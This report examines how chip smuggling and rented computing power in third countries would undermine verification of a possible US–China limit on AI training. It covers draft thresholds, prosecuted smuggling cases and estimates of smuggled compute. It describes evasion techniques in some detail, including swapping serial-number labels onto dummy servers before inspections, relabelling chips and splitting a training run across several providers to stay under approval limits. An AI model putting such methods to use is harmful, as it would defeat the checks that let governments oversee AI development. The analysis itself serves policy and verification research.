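# Chip smuggling and computing power in third countries as gaps in US–China AI verification

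## What would a US–China deal verify, and why does computing power abroad matter?

Verification is how each party to an arms control agreement checks that the others are complying. In nuclear arms control it has meant counting missiles, inspecting reactors and photographing bases from orbit. Several research groups have proposed a similar agreement for artificial intelligence, usually centred on the United States and China, that would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build and include checks that nobody is secretly building one above the limit. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026, and the two governments have announced no negotiations towards one.

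Most of the proposals depend on keeping track of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Some of those chips are in third countries (any country other than the United States and China), where neither government can send inspectors on its own authority. This leaves two gaps. Smugglers have moved chips subject to US export controls to undeclared locations, and Chinese companies remotely use chips they rent in data centres in other countries.

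### Why the proposals count chips

A current AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at each step. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a large run takes more than 10^24 of them (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

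Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, so developers use thousands of AI chips, also called accelerators. The best-known is Nvidia's H100. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing power, or "compute", in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single H100. US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

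A developer also needs data, skilled researchers and good algorithms, but these are very hard to inspect. An algorithm, for example, can be sent by email. AI chips, most of which are a type of processor called a GPU, are easier to inspect because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study from the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the bottlenecks in their production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore see nearly every new AI chip.

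Counting a company's chips shows what the company could do with them, but not what it is doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, which is called inference.

### A draft agreement with numbers in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out one version in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers regard AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft is severe, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Unlike some other proposals it has definite thresholds:

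- Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A developer would need approval, and would have to accept monitoring, for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be free of both.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the two countries would each run their own as well, because the system is designed for countries that do not trust each other. The coalition would try to bring in nearly every other country and would pressure those that stayed out.

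The upper threshold is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same FLOP can train a more capable model, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

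A training run of 10^24 FLOP, enough to break the ban, would take a thousand H100 chips about 29 days and 16 chips about five years. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No developer keeps its chips fully busy, so this estimate assumes 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip. At that rate, the run takes 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

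| H100s in use | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | about 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

These times depend on the assumed number format and utilisation. In their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which make an H100 about twice as fast, and 50% utilisation. Under those assumptions, 16 chips would take two years instead of five. The 16-chip limit also does little to enforce the lower threshold. A team with 16 chips in an office could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, without approval and without owning a cluster large enough to require monitoring.

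The 1,000-chip row is the most relevant to smuggling. At the 2025 price, a thousand H100s cost roughly $31 million, a modest sum for a large technology company, let alone a government, so a fairly small leak would be enough to break the ban under this draft. If negotiators chose a looser threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a thousand chips would need about eight years to reach it, and a cheat who wanted to finish quickly would need tens of thousands. How much smuggling an agreement can tolerate therefore depends heavily on its threshold, and any estimate of the number of missing chips has to be judged against that threshold.

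Scher and colleagues want the rest of the world included because they think a deal that bound only the United States and China would work only until the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years. Smuggling and rental raise a more immediate problem. Even before any third country catches up, a Chinese or American company could use chips abroad for a run that its own government had promised to prevent.

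### Three tasks, and how each fails abroad

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically feasible even if the threshold falls. On-site inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work, and could cut the power if doubts remained. If chip tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that matter. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips, because a smaller violation needs a smaller building. These are engineering judgements that leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are a large part of the difficulty in a third country.

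**Keeping monitored chips within the rules.** This task succeeds when no monitored facility is used for a violation. The main threat is foreign rental. An inspector's right of entry comes from the host state, the country where the data centre stands. If the host state is a non-party, meaning it has not joined the agreement, the site may have no monitoring at all, and a company from a party can rent there as freely as anyone. If the host state has joined, an inspector can watch the chips but still needs to know who the customer is and what else that customer is renting. Suppose a company rents 200 chips from each of five providers for 29 days. Each provider sees a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the authorities might well approve. Together the five runs make up a banned one, if the company can get the training to work over the slow links between sites. Smuggling matters less to this task because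 most smuggled chips would never have been in a monitored facility.

Smuggling directly defeats efforts to bring new chips under monitoring. It is usually called diversion, which means sending a controlled chip to a place or user other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. The seller's records show a delivery to a company in one country while the chips are on their way to another. Rental involves no diversion, because the chips are where the buyer said they would be, but a fully accurate register of their locations could still leave out who is using them. A lawful sale to a non-party also puts new chips outside the monitored sites.

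**Finding hidden chips.** Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. The main problem is therefore chips smuggled before that date. Factories certainly made them, but no record shows where they are now or who owns them. Rented chips are a different problem because only their user is hidden. They may be in a building that its operator openly advertises, so a search for undeclared buildings would miss them.

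Existing proposals focus mostly on declared data centres, and few address these problems. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors. Only two had a measure for detecting illegal chip trade. Two had know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute providers, in which a seller establishes who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would restrict non-parties' access to cloud computing.

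### Export control is not verification

Much of what is known about chips in third countries comes from the enforcement of US export controls. These are restrictions that one state places on what others may obtain, not the beginnings of a verification regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips may go to China, and China has no say. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again to include chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities use by remote access, meaning over a network without possessing the chips.

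Under bilateral verification, China would have to check American data centres, through its own inspectors or instruments it trusts, and the United States would have to check Chinese ones in the same way. US export controls don't help with this. They also don't cover the chips that China makes itself, which a verified limit on training would have to count along with those from Nvidia.

The incentives also differ. A US investigator who traces a smuggled chip to a Chinese data centre has no reason to tell Beijing, and Beijing has no reason to help with the search. Under US law, the chip is contraband as soon as it is diverted. Under an agreement, it would be a violation only if its owner failed to declare it or misused it, so Chinese companies would first have to declare hardware they were never supposed to have. They would presumably want assurances about what would happen to the chips and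 to whoever supplied them. Export enforcement, which aims to keep the chips out, involves no such declarations or assurances.

Export controls and an international agreement can work together. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would jointly apply export controls to countries outside the agreement. At present, though, the United States and China, which would have to lead any such coalition, disagree over the controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington may narrow the rental gap by acting alone, but it would do so without Chinese cooperation.

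### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing talk about AI but have not yet discussed limits on it in public. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, and both sides put the result in writing.

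The United States and China agreed on a continuing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua lists the same two items in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but the Chinese write "artificial intelligence" where the Americans write "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither account of the AI agreement mentions chips, training limits or inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not even clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

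In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could help officials if they later have to agree on what to measure, but it would not reveal where either side's chips are.

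Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after the new US chip rule. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for relations in general. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced no major breakthrough and that the American side was slower to publish its account.

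Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This was the most specific outcome reported, but the US broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This is the only restriction on AI that the two presidents reportedly share, and it is known only from the US side's account. Counting chips could not verify it, because it concerns how AI is used in war.

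An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted looks a long way off. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The next round of the US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

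## How are controlled chips smuggled to China through other countries?

Most public evidence on chip smuggling comes from American criminal cases. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The buyer is generally a company in a country where the chips need no US licence. It tells the seller that it will use the chips itself, then ships them on to China. The chips usually travel inside servers, large computers that typically hold eight AI chips each.

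| Case | Goods | Route | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, announced December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two other men face charges |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | United States to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, then China | One guilty plea; one defendant awaits trial; one has not appeared in court |
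| Earthmade, October 2026 | Over $300 million of hardware | Los Angeles area to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | Owner charged |
| Taiwanese case | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips | Through Japan and Indonesia | Charges in Taiwan |

Courts have tested few of these allegations. The details below are the prosecutors' account, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

The largest figure, $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, is the value of everything that one intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the amount that reached China only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went there. They don't give a number of chips, but it can be estimated roughly from a purchase order in the Earthmade case,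 which priced 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million buys about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips. Some of the Super Micro servers held newer chips that cost more, so the true number was probably lower. Even 5,000 H100s, though, would need only about six days to finish the 10^24 FLOP run that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

### The purchase

At the time of these cases, a seller needed a US licence to send the chips to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore. No official had to approve sales to those two countries in advance, so it was up to the seller to find out who the customer really was. The US began requiring licences for both countries in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

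Prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns its people. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", what to order, and worked with brokers who had customers in China.

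Company-1 may have been a much more substantial business than a typical front company. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter identified it as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort, and said the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Prosecutors have not publicly confirmed either name, and Alibaba has since denied ever diverting restricted chips. If the identification is right, a check on whether the customer was a real company with a reason to buy AI servers would have found nothing suspicious.

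The smuggling network targeted by Operation Gatekeeper began by buying chips inside the United States, where a sale is not an export. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Houston company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. He and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors allege that others in the network used straw buyers, who told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries to which exports needed no licence.

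Court documents show how one of Hsu's orders worked. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, The Wire China reported. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that carry the chips, with 2,400 chips in total. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions. Lenovo is not among those charged, and a customer may have ordinary reasons to split a large order. But more than $50 million of the money behind the scheme was wired from China. Hsu's bank could see the transfers and Lenovo could see the order, but neither had much reason to share that information with the other.

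### The papers

Before shipping controlled chips, a seller asks who the end user will be. The Super Micro defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly provided false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

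The auditors were evidently asking a good question, because a firm that buys thousands of servers needs somewhere to put them and a great deal of electricity to run them. But they got their answer from the customer, with help from one of their own managers. The landlord or the power company would have been a better source, since neither had an obvious stake in the sale.

Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an inquiry led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company had already cut ties with Liaw, so that finding does not cover him.

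In July 2026, Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three companies in the Aperia group, whose officers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. The alleged statements date from November 2023 to February 2025, according to *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026). A fraud charge depends on the lie to the supplier, so Singapore can bring one under its own law without enforcing American export controls. A host state outside a US–China agreement might be willing to give the same limited help.

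### Delivery and re-export

In the Super Micro case, American workers assembled many of the servers, which then went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for the final shipment to China.

The Earthmade indictment describes one shipment in more detail. Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles, and allegedly sold restricted servers to the Chinese government while claiming that the users were in Malaysia and Singapore. A packing list showed 27 H100 servers travelling from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate of Lui's allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. A Malaysian official may therefore have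 been told in writing where the servers went, but the public record does not show what the official did with the information. In 2024 Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies, which is odd if they were only carrying someone else's goods, because customers normally pay shippers. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and the court file listed no lawyer for him.

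In the Gatekeeper case, workers for Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", in US warehouses before the chips left the country. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts, so a customs officer who compared the boxes with the forms would have found that they matched. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly agreed to have the people inspecting the chips avoid mentioning China. Both men face charges, and the release records no plea from either.

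The charges in Taiwan concern 130 servers that allegedly moved through Japan and Indonesia. Their B300 chips are more advanced than the H100s and H200s in the Gatekeeper case. An Nvidia employee has also been implicated, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. The alleged route through Japan, a close American ally, suggests that smugglers don't only use countries with weak institutions or distant relations with the United States.

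Customs services along the route are well placed to notice re-export because they can see goods enter and leave, but each sees only its own border. In March 2025, Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam described an investigation into servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. He said his government did not know for certain whether they had stayed there and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help, Fortune (2025) reported.

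Trade records can reveal smuggling routes that don't show up in court cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Vietnam and India do not appear in the large American cases above. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server. Prosecutors are unlikely to spend years on a case of that size, but many small shipments can together supply a data centre.

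C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mention, so it would miss a box marked "computer parts". It believes its figures understate the problem. But no court has examined the 50 shipments it counted, and customs records show what somebody declared, which may not be what was in the box.

### The staged inspection

Super Micro's auditors and the US government went to inspect the servers Company-1 had supposedly kept. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummies".

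The dummies were in place for a company audit in August 2025. Some were used again in December, when a Commerce Department officer came to check that the servers were still there. Before the visit, Sun and a broker unpacked dummies in a rented warehouse. They loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, moved them onto the dummies, and packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

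In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Liaw has not pleaded guilty and Chang has yet to appear, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Liaw's trial is also set for that year. Sun's plea makes his part much harder to dispute, but it doesn't settle what Liaw and Chang knew or did.

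The trick depended on the servers being in storage. In a working data centre, a visitor would notice a rack that drew no power and gave off no heat. In a warehouse, a visitor expects boxes of switched-off equipment, and would have to choose to open one and plug in the contents to discover a fake. A second check, four months after the first, gave no extra protection against the same replicas.

### The sale in China

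Receiving the chips is legal in China, so sellers there have much less to hide. In 2025 the Financial Times found distributors in three provinces selling servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips, some of which advertised openly on social media. A unit cost about $489,000, around 50% more than in the United States, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. Some sellers offered to test the hardware for the buyer. Nvidia told the newspaper that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the reporters found no sign that Nvidia knew of the sales.

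These transactions leave ordinary business records. Tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company, sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. It is unclear where Sharetronic got the servers. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts and supplied by companies without credentials.

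The Chinese government is probably better placed than anyone to find smuggled chips, because it holds the invoices and procurement records and could ask banks and electricity companies for more. If a verified agreement gave it a reason to look, these records would be a good place to start, although buyers who expected a search would presumably become more careful about what they wrote down.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

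Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, including to Alibaba. It came under suspicion because it imported far more chips than Nvidia's staff saw in its data centres. Unlike in the cases above, prosecutors have not announced charges against it.

Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including 136,000 chips. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the data centres, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg put the overall gap at tens of thousands of chips.

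Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. According to Mohan, the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

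A shortfall like this can arise without smuggling. The customs records cover chips that crossed a border, while the visits covered only chips running in particular buildings. Chips in a warehouse, or waiting for a building to get electricity, would therefore appear only in the customs records. Megaspeed also made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to begin (the Trump administration scrapped it). A company trying to beat that deadline might well have bought chips before it had anywhere to put them.

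The counts could also be wrong. A shipment moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might appear twice in the import data. Nvidia's list of sites differed from Megaspeed's own descriptions, so some chips may have been in a data centre that nobody visited, and others may have gone to a lawful buyer in a third country.

These explanations may not cover everything. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings. The ones Nvidia did not see running were worth over $2 billion at the average price in the customs records, an expensive stock to leave in boxes while customers were waiting for computing power. The assurance about the warehouses also comes from the company that made the chips, without a published count. The evidence justifies a full inventory by serial number, with the machines switched on. Without that inventory, the evidence doesn't support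 either Nvidia's confidence or the claim that tens of thousands of chips went to China.

US officials had doubts about Megaspeed well before Bloomberg's report. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed the company's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that month, but the government statement that disclosed the list in November 2026 did not give the reason. Yet Nvidia still said publicly in late 2025 that its visits had found no diversion, and customs data show another batch of Blackwells arriving in November 2025, though server makers may have been delivering earlier orders.

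Documents that Reuters obtained fit another explanation, that the chips stayed in data centres abroad and Chinese firms rented them. The documents record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, including some with the Alibaba subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. They do not show any of the hardware reaching China, and the largest deals were for computing power from data centres abroad. Chinese firms could lawfully rent chips this way at the time, so a company could make a good deal of money from such customers without smuggling anything.

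On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. It cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Commerce can list a company because of a risk alone, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Singapore is also still investigating. Its police did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false statements in buying servers, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

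Commentators disagree about how much the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that it omits a provision covering goods made abroad, and Nvidia's chips mostly come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Commerce will also refuse licences for Megaspeed by default, so the company should now find it very hard to buy advanced AI chips lawfully, but the listing does not help locate the chips Megaspeed already has.

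Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had made a serious effort to know its customers. Nvidia says it has formed a committee to oversee export compliance, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### A serial number in Shanghai

In late November 2026, Bloomberg traced a restricted machine by its serial number. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the machine, a GB300 NVL72, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that is about the size of a large fridge and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. The lender's filing included the serial number, and a public warranty database showed that the manufacturer was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

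After checking its records, Gigabyte said on 30 November that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte does not know how the rack got to Shanghai. The data centre has links to Megaspeed, but Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* noted that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips there. Shanghai Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business.

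The trace worked because a borrower in Shanghai had given its bank the serial number. If someone had moved that number onto a replica in Malaysia, as Sun did with Super Micro's stickers, an inspector there might have recorded the rack as present. Company-1's papers and labels were both allegedly false, and the visits to its warehouses caught neither. A verifier would have to test the hardware itself, and more than once, because someone can ship a real server to China the day after an inspector has seen it running.

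## How much computing power has been smuggled?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips in China, so the published totals are estimates based on court papers and press reports. The most detailed is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

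At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time. At the top of the range, most of the AI computing power in China would be smuggled.

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The diversion method estimates how many chips leave the lawful supply chain, and the resale method estimates how many smuggled chips are sold in China. Smugglers have to divert and resell nearly every chip, so the two methods should give similar totals. For each method, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the total. The spread of the results gives the range.

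### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts from a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were Blackwells, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. The Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) cases account for almost 90% of the total.

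The estimates for Company-1 and Megaspeed are both uncertain. Prosecutors allege that most of what Company-1 ordered from Super Micro ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went there. Nobody has charged Megaspeed, and Epoch AI's estimate for it ranges from zero to 50,000 smuggled chips. The correct number is zero if those chips stayed in data centres abroad for Chinese customers to rent.

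The researchers then subtract about 20% for inaccurate reporting and divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Their median rate is 25%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion, where they put detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. They expect smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier deals.

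A simplified example, which is not Epoch AI's own calculation, shows how much the total depends on this rate. Adding three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting 20% leaves roughly 150,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 33% | 450,000 |
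| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the crude version comes fairly close. Epoch AI gives the range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. This discrepancy barely affects the central estimate, because the medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%), but it does affect the bottom of the range, which in the example is 190,000 with the 80% figure and 250,000 with the 60% figure.

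Dividing by 25% assumes three undiscovered chips for every known one. That is plausible for small dealers but less plausible for Super Micro, because it implies that several more schemes of that size have gone unnoticed, and large schemes leave more traces in customs data and company audits. If large cases are easier to find, applying the same detection rate to every case makes the total too high. However, Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before charges became public, so investigators may already know of other large cases that are not yet public.

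Megaspeed may have smuggled nothing. Removing it altogether would cut the example's central figure, in the 25% row, by more than a quarter, from 600,000 to about 440,000.

### Counting sellers instead

For the resale route, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024. It widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when reporters gave fewer such counts.

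Sales per seller are much less certain. The researchers assume that each seller sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, they allow for rates of up to about 40,000 a year. Washington had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported that a single seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in those months.

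The estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips per seller, and because both ranges are wide, the range for the total is much wider. The 2024 total would be under 8,000 chips with 38 sellers and 204 chips each, but 1.8 million with 150 sellers and 12,000 chips each. The simulation rarely comes near either extreme because it varies the size of individual sellers, but it still produces very high totals fairly often. The researchers also scale up the result to include chips that buyers import without a dealer, which they think are about 18% of the total. Their median for this route is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

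To combine the routes, Epoch AI averages simulated results from one with simulated results from the other, giving the diversion route more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the 700,000 of the route with less weight because both routes occasionally produce very large totals, which pull the averages up.

Averaging also narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, although the diversion route alone goes as low as 180,000 and the resale route as low as 230,000. Narrowing the range this way assumes that the routes are independent, so that a mistake in one would often offset a mistake in the other. But five cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers on sale in China may have come from the Super Micro scheme, so the lower bound of 290,000 is less reliable than it looks. The researchers also call it "almost certain"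 that the true total is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion route that goes as low as 180,000.

### Two other estimates

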